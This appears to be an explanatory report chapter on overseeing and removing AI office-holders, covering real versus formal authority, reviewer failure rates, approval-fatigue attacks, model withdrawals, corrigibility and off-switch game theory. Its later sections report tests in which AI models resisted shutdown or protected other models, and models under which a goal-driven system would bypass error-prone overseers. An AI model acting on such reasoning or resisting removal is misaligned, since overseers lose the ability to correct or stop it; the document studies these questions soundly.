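The results from shops and simulations would help the oven-maker's board decide which model to appoint and how closely to check its routine work, but not predict how the model would handle a takeover bid. The bidder's advisers would be trying to persuade the model, as managing director, to accept. A shopkeeper finds out within weeks whether a price was too high, while shareholders might not know for years whether the model was right to refuse a bid. The tests also contain no conflict of interest like choosing between accounting packages when the model's developer sells one of them. Until somebody measures how AI systems behave in such cases, the board has good reason to keep those decisions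 for humans.

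## Whether human approval and review decide anything

If only a board's human directors can decide how to respond to a takeover bid, they have formal authority over the decision. But if everything they know about the bid comes from their AI managing director, they will probably follow its recommendation, and the AI will then have real authority. Human approval and review therefore matter only to the extent that the humans find things out for themselves.

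### A model of who decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, analyse a boss and a subordinate choosing one project from several. At first neither knows which projects are good. The boss finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. Some projects would be disastrous, so whoever doesn't find out would rather do nothing than pick one at random.

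The boss always has the right to decide. An informed boss chooses the best project for the company, whatever the subordinate proposes. An uninformed boss accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, because any change might make it worse. If the boss is informed in a share *E* of cases and the subordinate, independently, in a share *e*, then the boss makes the actual decision in a share *E* of cases and the subordinate in a share (1 − *E*) × *e*. In the remaining cases neither knows enough and the company does nothing.

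Suppose an online retailer's AI manager handles 400 decisions a day and a human must approve each one. The approver needs six minutes to judge a decision properly, so they can judge 80 in an eight-hour day. *E* is therefore 80 / 400 = 0.2, and the approver signs the other 320 without reading them. If the system knows enough to make a proposal in 90 per cent of cases, *e* is 0.9. The table shows who really decides, and what happens if the business grows to 1,600 decisions a day with the same approver.

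| Decisions a day | *E* | Human decides | AI system decides | Nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.2 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% |

The approver's formal authority is the same in both rows, since nothing happens without their signature.

The cost to the retailer depends on how well the system's choices suit it. Aghion and Tirole use α for the share of the best possible profit that the company can expect when the subordinate gets its way. If the best option is worth *B*, the expected profit from a decision is *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*, before the cost of the approver's time. Here *E* is the probability that the approver identifies the best option, and *e* is the probability that the system identifies the option it prefers. Judging one more decision properly is therefore worth (1 − α*e*) × *B*. If *e* is 0.9, this is $190 for a $1,000 decision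 when α is 0.9 and $550 when α is 0.5, so the retailer should spend its approver's time on the kinds of decision where it trusts the system least.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the ideal organisation always gives a boss more subordinates than the boss can supervise well, which encourages the subordinates to take initiative. The retailer gains nothing comparable from overloading the person who approves an AI manager's decisions.

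The model also shows how approval differs from later review. If a boss lets work begin and can stop it only at a cost, the boss will step in only when the loss exceeds that cost, so even a perfect reviewer will leave many small mistakes uncorrected. If the oven-maker's AI managing director orders $150,000 of steel and cancelling would cost $7,500, a reviewer who finds the same steel for $5,000 less elsewhere will let the order stand. Someone who had to approve the order beforehand could have refused it.

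### What a random sample catches

The oven-maker planned for humans to review each of its small decisions within a week. At six minutes each, reviewing 585 decisions a week would take 58.5 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. A firm that cannot spare that much staff time will have to review a sample.

If a reviewer checks a random 20 per cent of decisions, a single bad one has a 20 per cent chance of being in the sample. If there are five bad decisions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, but on average it will contain only one of the five. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the reviewer would have to check about 45 per cent of all decisions.

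Reviewing a sample of an AI system's work offers little protection against a single disastrous contract, but it works much better for a fault that repeats. If a mistake in the system's instructions affects 20 orders, a 20 per cent sample has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the reviewer can then search for the others. AI systems often make the same mistake many times, so sampling may suit them better than it suits human staff.

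The reviewer also has to recognise a bad decision when they see it, and these calculations assume that they always do.

### Experiments on people who oversee AI

Doubts about human oversight are older than AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that told people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use automated advice. Green concluded that people could not do what the policies expected, and that the policies could do harm because having a human involved made it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms.

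Much of that research studied people who received a single score or recommendation. An AI agent returns finished work, which can take longer to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six Python programming tasks each with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

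Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, but the successful participants also spent more of their time without typing, which may mean they were reading and thinking.

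Skill in the task helped more than familiarity with AI. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, although both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A board might therefore choose badly if it picked an approver who knew a lot about AI but little about leases.

If the retailer's approver examines 20 per cent of decisions and, as in these results, recognises 39 per cent of the bad ones among them, only about 8 per cent of bad decisions get caught. With a random sample of the same size, the chance of catching at least one of five bad decisions falls from 67 per cent to about 34 per cent. The 39 per cent figure may not apply to management decisions, because it comes from programming tasks, and detection rates varied from 8 to 75 per cent between those tasks. But a bad lease can look as plausible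 as bad code, and there are no automatic checks for it.

Better displays may not stop people from accepting an AI agent's wrong answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that carries out tasks on the web. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of its steps with summaries. Ten of the twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the most errors with a summary that set out the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

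For the third study, the researchers built a new display that stated the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, a company that bought such a display might save reviewers' time without catching more mistakes.

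Outside the laboratory, people often stop reviewing requests at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files, and human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, typically because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. A short command to run a setup program, for example, looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves anything hidden in that program. A request to "approve supplier agreement 114" similarly leaves out the terms being approved.

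Researchers call this decline in attention "approval fatigue", and attackers could cause it deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. For example, a dishonest supplier could hide one bad contract among 200 trivial amendments.

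### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text on activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

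None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment came into force six days earlier, according to the National Law Review. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, as the trade association Leaseurope reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

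The Act classifies AI systems by their use and has no category for those that hold office. If the oven-maker operated in Europe, Article 14 would probably apply when its AI managing director dismissed an employee, but not when it ordered steel or sold a factory.

Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a decision or a share of errors that overseers must catch. An employer could buy a system with a stop button, appoint an overseer who knows about automation bias, and still give that person 1,600 decisions a day to review.

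Showing reviewers how well they have done may help a little. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, although their confidence barely changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the experiment had no comparison group that worked without seeing its results.

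### Whether reviewers can trust the records

A reviewer who looks at a decision weeks later depends on records of what the AI system did and why. The system's written reasoning may not reliably show why it acted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research suggesting that the explanations AI models give may not match how they reached their answers.

An organisation could also accidentally make the reasoning less informative. If it kept replacing or re-instructing its AI office-holder until the log showed no problems, it might end up with a system that left problems out of the log.

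Records of actions can also be wrong. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the log of one participant's pizza-ordering agent listed three items added to the online basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket had only two items. The signed record that Delaware's draft bill requires would not prevent such an error, because a false entry can have a valid signature. The participant could have caught the mistake by looking at the basket, and a reviewer can likewise compare a log with bank statements and delivery notes.

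Even with good records, somebody has to notice that something is wrong. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several had not realised that they were failing to check its work properly until it produced something they did not expect.

Discovering a mistake late can be expensive because the AI system keeps making decisions in the meantime. At 400 decisions a day, the retailer's AI manager would make 24,000 in 60 days. Some would depend on the original mistake. For example, a wrong sales forecast could lead to months of wrong orders. By then it may be too late to cancel the contracts, and reviewers can only establish what happened.

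### How a private AI adviser can weaken a board

AI can also reduce a board's control over a human chief executive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chief executive finds a possible deal and then tries to assess it. A chief executive who can't assess the deal could ask the board for help, but asking reveals a weakness, and the board may look for a replacement. Shareholders therefore do best with a somewhat friendly board, which sometimes keeps a chief executive it ought to replace. With a stricter board, the chief executive would not ask for help and the company would lose the board's advice.

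Now the chief executive gets an AI system that can assess some deals on its own. The board still gives better advice, but consulting the AI system is private and will not lead to a dismissal. To keep the chief executive asking the board for help, shareholders have to make it even friendlier.

Ferreira and Li illustrate their model with a board that can solve 60 per cent of the problems a chief executive brings to it and an AI system that can solve 20 per cent. With the other values they use, the chance that the board is free to dismiss a chief executive who asks for help falls from 50 per cent to about 28 per cent. Half of the chief executives in the example need help, so the overall chance of replacement falls from 25 per cent to about 14 per cent. The company loses value because it keeps weak chief executives for longer. The chief executives don't gain either, because shareholders can pay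 them less for a safer job.

In this model, the chief executive still goes to the board and never relies on the AI system's answer, so the harm comes from having the option to rely on it. The board also becomes friendlier when an AI tool makes the chief executive better at assessing deals, but in that case the company gains overall because more of its deals succeed.

Giving the board its own AI tools helps if they improve its advice, because the chief executive then has more reason to consult it. But if AI improves the chief executive's alternatives by the same amount, the board still ends up weaker. The tools would have to improve the board's advice by much more than that.

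A more surprising result is that the board gains nothing from AI that lets it discover the chief executive's problems independently. This depends on the assumption that shareholders have already set pay and dismissal terms so that the chief executive prefers to disclose problems, which leaves the board nothing to discover. An AI managing director has no salary or career that could create this incentive, so independent information remains valuable to a board that oversees one.

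Nobody has yet tested this theoretical model's predictions on real boards. The model also assumes that the company can neither stop the chief executive from consulting AI nor find out about it. A company that provided the AI system itself and let directors see the questions might reduce the problem, although a chief executive could always use a private account. The oven-maker's human chair and finance director could also consult AI privately, so a board should not assume that the humans who oversee an AI office-holder will admit when they lack the knowledge they need.

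### Whether oversight will erode as systems improve

Some people think human oversight will become less necessary whatever boards do. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes a company whose software prepares tax returns and updates itself when the tax code changes. Today its directors might have human specialists check the updates. Once the software is better than the specialists, the directors could meet their legal duties just by making sure that it stays better, perhaps by confirming that it is up to date. Accountants aren't expected to check a pocket calculator by hand, and Fagan expects the need for directors' oversight to shrink in the same way, one task at a time. Fagan also notes that the law already lets managers rely on subordinates in good faith.

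The model of formal and real authority gives Fagan some support. The value of judging another decision is (1 − α*e*) × *B*, which falls as the system improves. With α at 0.9 and *B* at $1,000, raising *e* from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts that value from $190 to $109. If α also rises to 0.99, the value falls to about $20, less than many reviewers' time would cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes related work by Susan Athey and colleagues, in which workers put less effort into gathering information if an AI system often makes the decision. An organisation may then do better leaving the decision to people, even if the AI system predicts more accurately.

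People also relax after a run of successes. One AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

But a company needs to know α to decide how much to check, and it learns α mainly by checking. If the retailer stopped reviewing decisions because its AI manager had been reliable for a year, it would have no good way to notice if the vendor's next update made the manager worse. Comparing the manager to a calculator doesn't help, because arithmetic has one right answer that any other calculator will confirm, while competent directors can disagree for years about whether a company should have accepted a takeover bid.

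Fagan's remaining duty, making sure that the system stays better than humans, is also harder than it sounds, because it requires a comparison with people who can still do the work. If the tax company let all its specialists go, it would soon have nobody to compare the system with. Another interviewee said their coding skills were already "getting rusty" from relying on AI, and in the experiment the least skilled programmers caught the fewest defects.

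Fagan is probably right about tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as calculating tax on an ordinary salary. Human review of each calculation will come to look wasteful. Fagan's argument is much weaker for the large decisions that boards exist to make, and Fagan accepts that boards remain essential wherever humans are still better than AI or at least competitive with it, including at monitoring.

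### What gives reviewers more control

An organisation can raise *E* by asking people to judge fewer, larger decisions. If 40 of the retailer's 400 daily decisions involve 80 per cent of the money, the approver could spend 12 minutes on each of those 40 and leave the rest to sampling. They would examine 80 per cent of the money at stake, compared with an average of 20 per cent if they spent six minutes on each of 80 decisions chosen at random. Approval thresholds like the oven-maker's serve this purpose. The retailer could also replace many small decisions with one large one by having the approver set the rule for discounts instead of judging each discount.

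Someone still has to choose which decisions matter enough to need human review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. In that study, reviewers labelled 125 actions by AI agents as risky or not. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An instruction to "refer risky decisions to a human" is therefore too vague, and the board should name the kinds of decision that must be referred.

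Hiring more reviewers helps if each has their own decisions to judge. If five people share responsibility for the same decision, each may leave the work to the others. Aghion and Tirole find a similar effect among business partners, who each receive only part of the profit from careful supervision. Naming a reviewer for each decision makes it clear who should have checked it.

Reviewers also need information that did not come from the AI system. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the idea of real authority to AI that supports managers, and points out that a system can gain this authority by choosing which options the managers see. Suppose the oven-maker's AI managing director offers the board two factory sites and recommends the cheaper. The directors can reject either, but they can't choose a site they have never heard of. They could ask an estate agent for a separate list, or require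 the system to show the options it rejected.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. For a large decision, such as selling a factory, a director could read the underlying documents and write down a provisional answer before opening the recommendation. This takes longer, so it is less suited to routine decisions such as approving an invoice.

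An organisation can easily promise reviewers enough time and then fail to give it to them. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss is more likely to approve a proposal unread when the decision is urgent. They also suggest that a subordinate with a self-serving project might submit it late for that reason, so a late proposal deserves more attention than usual. A board can reduce the pressure by having proposals lapse unless someone approves them by the deadline, though it would need an exception for emergencies.

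Finally, a reviewer has to be free to refuse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that approval is meaningful only if the person giving it can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Otherwise the approver risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a decision they could not control. Small details of procedure can also discourage refusal. An approver who has to write a page of reasons to reject a proposal but can accept it with one click will accept more proposals, especially late in the day.

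A board can test whether its reviewers have real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate, but a low count could mean that the proposals were good or that nobody read them. To tell the difference, the board could secretly add 50 flawed proposals to a month's work, with safeguards so that none takes effect. If the reviewers catch 40, their approval is a real check on the AI system. If they catch five, the board should assume that the system is making the decisions and limit the system's powers.

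The planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The sample is small, but it suggests that the effect of a visible mistake wears off quickly, so a board that tests its reviewers once a year probably won't keep them careful until the next test.

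## Whether an AI office-holder can be removed in practice

If the oven-maker's reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the board can narrow its AI managing director's powers. If the losses continue, the board will want to replace the system. Unlike a dismissed human, the AI will keep working until somebody stops it.

### Four acts of removal

Removing an AI office-holder takes four separate acts. The board has to end the appointment. The bank and others have to withdraw the system's credentials, meaning the passwords, digital signatures and account permissions it uses to act. Somebody has to stop the software. The company then has to undo or honour what the system did.

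Suppose the board votes to dismiss its AI managing director, which has been buying far too much steel. Different people perform the four acts, so one can fail even if the other three succeed.

| Act | Who performs it | What happens if only this act fails |
|---|---|---|
| End the appointment | The board | The firm's managing director cannot sign anything, and nobody else has clear authority to sign instead |
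| Withdraw the credentials | The bank, suppliers' ordering sites and the firm's IT staff | A purchasing agent that the managing director created keeps ordering steel with the old passwords |
| Stop the software | IT staff or the vendor | Supervisors keep asking the system what to do and following its answers |
| Undo or honour its acts | The new management | The firm misses the date for cancelling $150,000 of steel it does not need |

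A system that has lost its formal authority still has real authority if supervisors keep following its answers. Removal can also fail if people reverse the system's decisions before shutting it down. For example, if the finance director cancels a steel order while the system is still running, the system may detect a shortage and order the steel again the next morning.

The organisation should revoke the system's credentials first, because a system that has lost its title but kept its bank access can still spend money. The bank, however, will want to see a board resolution before it blocks the managing director. The board could pass a resolution that takes effect when the bank confirms the block. Somebody should then attempt a one-dollar payment with the old credentials to check that it fails.

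Removing an AI office-holder is easier if all its requests pass through one piece of software that humans control, as in Blycha and colleagues' design. Changing one setting then blocks both the AI managing director and the agents it created. A firm that issued passwords one at a time has to find and revoke each of them.

### Outsiders who have not heard

A company can be bound by the acts of a manager it has already dismissed. The Innovation Attorney distinguishes actual authority, which a company's own documents grant, from apparent authority, which comes from what the company has communicated to an outsider. Dismissal ends actual authority at once, but apparent authority generally lasts until the outsider has notice of the change or other reason to doubt that the old arrangement continues.

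In the English case of *Summers v Solomon* (1857), the owner of a jewellery shop had to pay for goods ordered by a former manager because nobody had told the supplier that the manager had left. While the manager worked at the shop, he ordered stock and the owner regularly paid the bills. After leaving, he ordered more jewellery in the owner's name and absconded with it.

That manager had to commit fraud, but an AI system that nobody has stopped only has to carry on as before. If the oven-maker's system orders more steel at eleven on Monday from a supplier it has used for a year, the supplier can probably hold the firm to the order. In most countries software cannot legally be an agent, because an agent must be a person, but a court could reach the same result by treating the order as the firm's own message.

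Limiting an AI manager's authority or dismissing it gives the company little protection if outsiders don't know. The Innovation Attorney considers an AIC whose internal checks fail silently and let through a contract outside the AI manager's limits. An outsider who had no way of knowing about the limit could probably still enforce the contract.

The oven-maker therefore has to tell people. It can write to its regular suppliers and customers, publish a notice for everyone else and update the public company records. The delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose would be faster, because a supplier's software could check them before each order. A supplier that could easily have checked but did not would struggle to argue that its belief was reasonable.

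### Contracts and duties that outlive the system

The five-year warehouse lease that the system signed in February still binds the firm if someone else is managing it in March. The firm must also pay the staff the system hired, repair ovens under the guarantees it offered and file tax returns for the months it was in charge. The firm can cancel the steel order for $7,500, and it may be able to escape a contract if the other side knew that the system was exceeding its powers. But a landlord who dealt honestly has no reason to release the firm from the lease. Even if the state dissolves a Delaware AIC, the company's contracts might remain in force.

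Stopping an AI system does not cancel standing payments, automatic renewals or price changes already scheduled in the bank's software or on the firm's website. The successor's first job is to list these commitments, using records that the old system could not edit.

The firm may also need the old system after dismissing it. If a shareholder sues over a sale two years later, an expert can rerun the decision only if the same model is still available. A company that rents its model from a developer usually cannot keep a copy. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists all three models that ran its office shop in 2025 as retired. Anthropic has promised to preserve its old models and hopes to offer them publicly again someday, but a defendant cannot rely on that. It would be safer to run the repeated test when the system makes a large decision, and store the results.

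### Who can set a removal in motion

The owner or the board can start a removal by a vote. A court may declare the appointment void, and a regulator may have the power to suspend, as in Delaware's draft. But a court cannot punish software for ignoring an order, as it could a human director, so the order works only if the court can compel someone who is able to carry it out. A Kazakh court that ruled against SKAI could enforce its ruling fairly easily, because the supercomputer belongs to a company in the fund's portfolio.

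The developer of the underlying model can take an AI office-holder out of service without anyone's vote. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

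A company with Fable 5 as its managing director would have lost access to it on a Friday evening, even if the system was performing well and the shareholders were content. The appointment would have stayed in force, so for 19 days the company would have had a managing director that could not act. Buying the model through a cloud host would not have helped. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why* reports that Amazon Web Services confirmed Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions. Another order remains possible, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce". Albania's AI minister, Diella, uses models from OpenAI, so a similar American order to OpenAI could disable a member of a foreign government.

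National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular AI model. It suggests that companies review which models their software calls and what the software does when one is unavailable, and it identifies a particular risk for companies that adopt the latest model automatically. The order came within days of Fable 5's launch, so a company that had automatically switched its AI managing director to Fable 5 might have lost the use of it within a week.

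Anthropic's other models kept working, and a company's software could have switched to one of them. But an automatic switch would put in office a system that the board had never appointed. The board could avoid this by appointing a standby model in advance, with lower limits, perhaps enough to pay regular suppliers and answer customers.

Developers ordinarily withdraw a model by retiring it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retirement, after which requests to the model fail. Customers of Claude 2 had six months' notice, but every retirement announced since December 2025 has come with about two months'. Each current model also has a date before which Anthropic does not expect to retire it, usually a year after release. If the oven-maker appointed Claude Opus 4.8 for 12 months from 1 January 2027, that date would be 28 May 2027, less than five months into the term. A board should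 therefore base the term on the model's date rather than the calendar year, and leave time to test a successor.

If the developer lets customers download a model, a company can run it on its own computers, outside the developer's control. The company would then lose a useful backup, because no outsider could stop the system if the people inside the company failed to.

### Who runs the firm the next day

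The oven-maker's managing director makes 600 decisions a week, or 120 each working day. At six minutes per decision, a human replacement would need 12 hours a day, and making a decision usually takes longer than checking one. The replacement would have to let supervisors arrange shifts, pay regular invoices by fixed rules and postpone whatever can wait.

A new manager would also lack the system's knowledge of the business. A human predecessor may leave angry and refuse to answer questions, but the firm could keep the old AI system running for a month, without credentials, so that the new manager can ask it why it chose a certain supplier. Its answers may be wrong, and the firm can't do this if the developer has withdrawn the model.

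Dependence on the system can make a lawful removal cost more than it saves. The oven-maker sells about $770,000 of ovens a week. Suppose an unprepared handover would cost it a fifth of its sales for six weeks, and that 40 cents of each lost dollar would have been profit. The lost profit would be 6 × 0.2 × $770,000 × 0.4, or about $370,000. If the board expects the system's mistakes to cost $250,000 over the rest of its term, the firm will save money by keeping a managing director that the board knows is bad. The vendor could also raise its price considerably before it was worth the firm's while to leave.

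If preparation shortened the disruption to one week, the loss would fall to about $62,000, saving $308,000 each time, and the board would dismiss the system. A standby manager who costs $100,000 a year would pay for themselves if the firm suddenly had to replace its managing director about once every three years. Retirements come more often than that, although two months' notice makes them less disruptive than a sudden order.

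The standby manager could be the finance director's deputy, who spends a day a week on the managing director's work and so knows the suppliers and passwords. The firm could also use a model from another developer, which costs less but may miss some of the same problems as the first model.

The handover needs rehearsal. Once a quarter, the chair could suspend the AI managing director's credentials for a day and let the standby run the firm. The board would learn which of the 120 decisions the standby could make, which of the others could wait, and which nobody could make because only the system had access to the necessary account. The first rehearsal might go badly, so it would be wise to hold it on a quiet day.

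A fixed term makes these preparations harder to neglect, unless renewing it takes only a click. The standby should run the firm for at least a few days between terms.

### Corrigibility

These arrangements treat the AI system as a machine that neither helps nor hinders its own removal. AI safety researchers have studied how to build one that helps. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a "corrigible" AI system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system would at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off. It would not manipulate or deceive them, it would tend to repair broken safety measures or report the damage, and it would preserve their control over any new agents it created.

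A corrigible AI managing director would hand over its accounts in good order and would not hide a bad quarter to keep its job. If it noticed that the chair's suspension switch no longer worked, it would report the fault. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" aim than specifying all human values. Directors who disagree about strategy can still all want the power to dismiss the managing director.

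Soares and colleagues argue that most goals would give a capable system a reason to resist removal. A system built to maximise the firm's profit can earn more profit if it stays in charge, so it has a reason to prevent its dismissal even if it does not fear being switched off. They examine the simple remedy of rewarding the system for shutting down when somebody presses a button.

The reward for shutting down must equal what the system expects to get by staying in office, or the system will have an incentive to influence the decision. Suppose it expects 100 points if it stays. With a shutdown reward of 60, it gains by stopping people from pressing the button, while with a reward of 140 it gains by provoking them to press it, perhaps by causing a scandal. The right figure would also change with the firm's prospects.

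They also reject adding penalties for deception, because the system would then have a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalties did not cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They did not find a design that met all their conditions.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the general argument shows as much as its supporters think. An AI system may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying in office may serve one goal and conflict with another, so predicting whether the system will resist removal requires knowing its goals and how it weighs them. Thorstad also argues that proposed solutions impose a "safety tax" by making systems perform worse. Thorstad's main target is the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which would require much more than an AI managing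 director being hard to remove.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, found conditions under which an AI system would have an incentive to leave people in control. In their model, the system's only goal is to benefit its human overseer, but it doesn't know whether an action it is considering would do so. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the system off.

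A human who always judges correctly will stop only harmful actions, so the system never loses by waiting for the human's decision. If it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, it strictly gains by waiting, because the decision provides information it lacked.

Real humans make mistakes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recasts the game with two simple probabilities, one for whether the action is good and one for whether the human acts rationally, and an example in that form shows the effect. Suppose the oven-maker's AI managing director wants to launch a new product. The launch is worth +10 to the firm with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting alone therefore yields

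0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

on average, which is better than the 0 it would get from switching itself off. If it defers to a human who makes the wrong choice at a rate ε, the human allows a good launch with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε. Deferring yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε = 8 − 12ε.

The average is above 4 only if the human's error rate, ε, is below one third. A human who errs 10 per cent of the time raises it to 6.8. One who errs 40 per cent of the time lowers it to 3.2, and a system that aimed only to maximise the firm's benefit would then bypass them.

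The limit also depends on how confident the system is.

| Probability that the launch is good | Acting alone | Deferring | Deferring is better while ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12ε | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11ε | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1ε | 2% |

A system that is 99 per cent sure will defer only to an almost perfect overseer. That may be reasonable if its confidence is justified, but a system that is wrongly confident will be just as hard to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want designers to represent a system's uncertainty accurately. Making the system artificially unsure would give it more reason to defer but make it less useful.

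In this example, blocking good launches is twice as damaging as missing bad ones. If the human blocks a share *f* of good launches and misses a share *m* of bad ones, deferring yields 8 × (1 − *f*) − 4 × *m*, which beats acting alone only if 2*f* + *m* is less than 1. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed to fix 61 per cent of silent defects. An overseer who missed that share of bad launches but never blocked a good one would still raise the average from 4 to about 5.6. An overseer who approved everything would leave it at 4, so the system would gain nothing by keeping them in control or by removing them.

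### Assumptions and objections

The result depends most on the assumption that the system shares the human's goal. If its goal is different, the human's decision to switch it off gives it no information it can use. Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that uncertainty alone does not solve this. They imagine a system built to maximise people's internal satisfaction but unsure how to do so. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

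The model also leaves out the cost of the human's time. In the example with a 10 per cent error rate, deferring is worth 2.8 more than acting alone, so the system should stop asking if each question costs the firm more than that. The model covers only one decision, and the human is the system's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a system with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

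The fixed error rate is another simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which may not hold for an overworked director. They also accept that some people should not have the switch, such as a toddler being taken to preschool by a self-driving car. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds Ryan Carey's objection that a system with a mistaken picture of the human's values or competence may refuse correction even if its designers followed the theory.

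Private knowledge causes a further problem, even if the AI means well and the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with a program that will delete some files. The program is equally likely to be made for the old or the new version of the user's operating system. The assistant knows which version the program is for, and the user knows which version is installed. Running the right program gains 3 points on the old version and 5 on the new one. Running the old program on the new version loses 1 point, while running the new program on the old version crashes the computer and loses 5.

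If the assistant always asks before running the program, it and the user can average at most 1 point. If it runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average rises to 1.75. The best joint strategy therefore sometimes bypasses the user. An AI managing director that has read thousands of documents the board has not read is often in the assistant's position. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, can make the system defer less.

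Today's language models do not use such formulas to decide how to behave, so the game does not show whether the oven-maker's system would accept dismissal. It still suggests that an AI system's overseers should know the business well, because a well-meaning system has less reason to defer to people who are often wrong.

### Behaviour under threat of replacement

AI models in tests have sometimes acted to avoid shutdown or replacement. In April 2026, tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni* reported on a University of California study in which all seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, often acted to protect another model.

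Critics reply that such tests are contrived. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that researchers have removed every acceptable way out, or chosen goals that encouraged the behaviour they were looking for. Thorstad adds that much of the resistance in one prominent study came from unclear instructions. When another team told three leading models how to shut down, or why, the resistance disappeared. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) also cautions that choosing to keep running in a test does not show that a model has a motive to survive.

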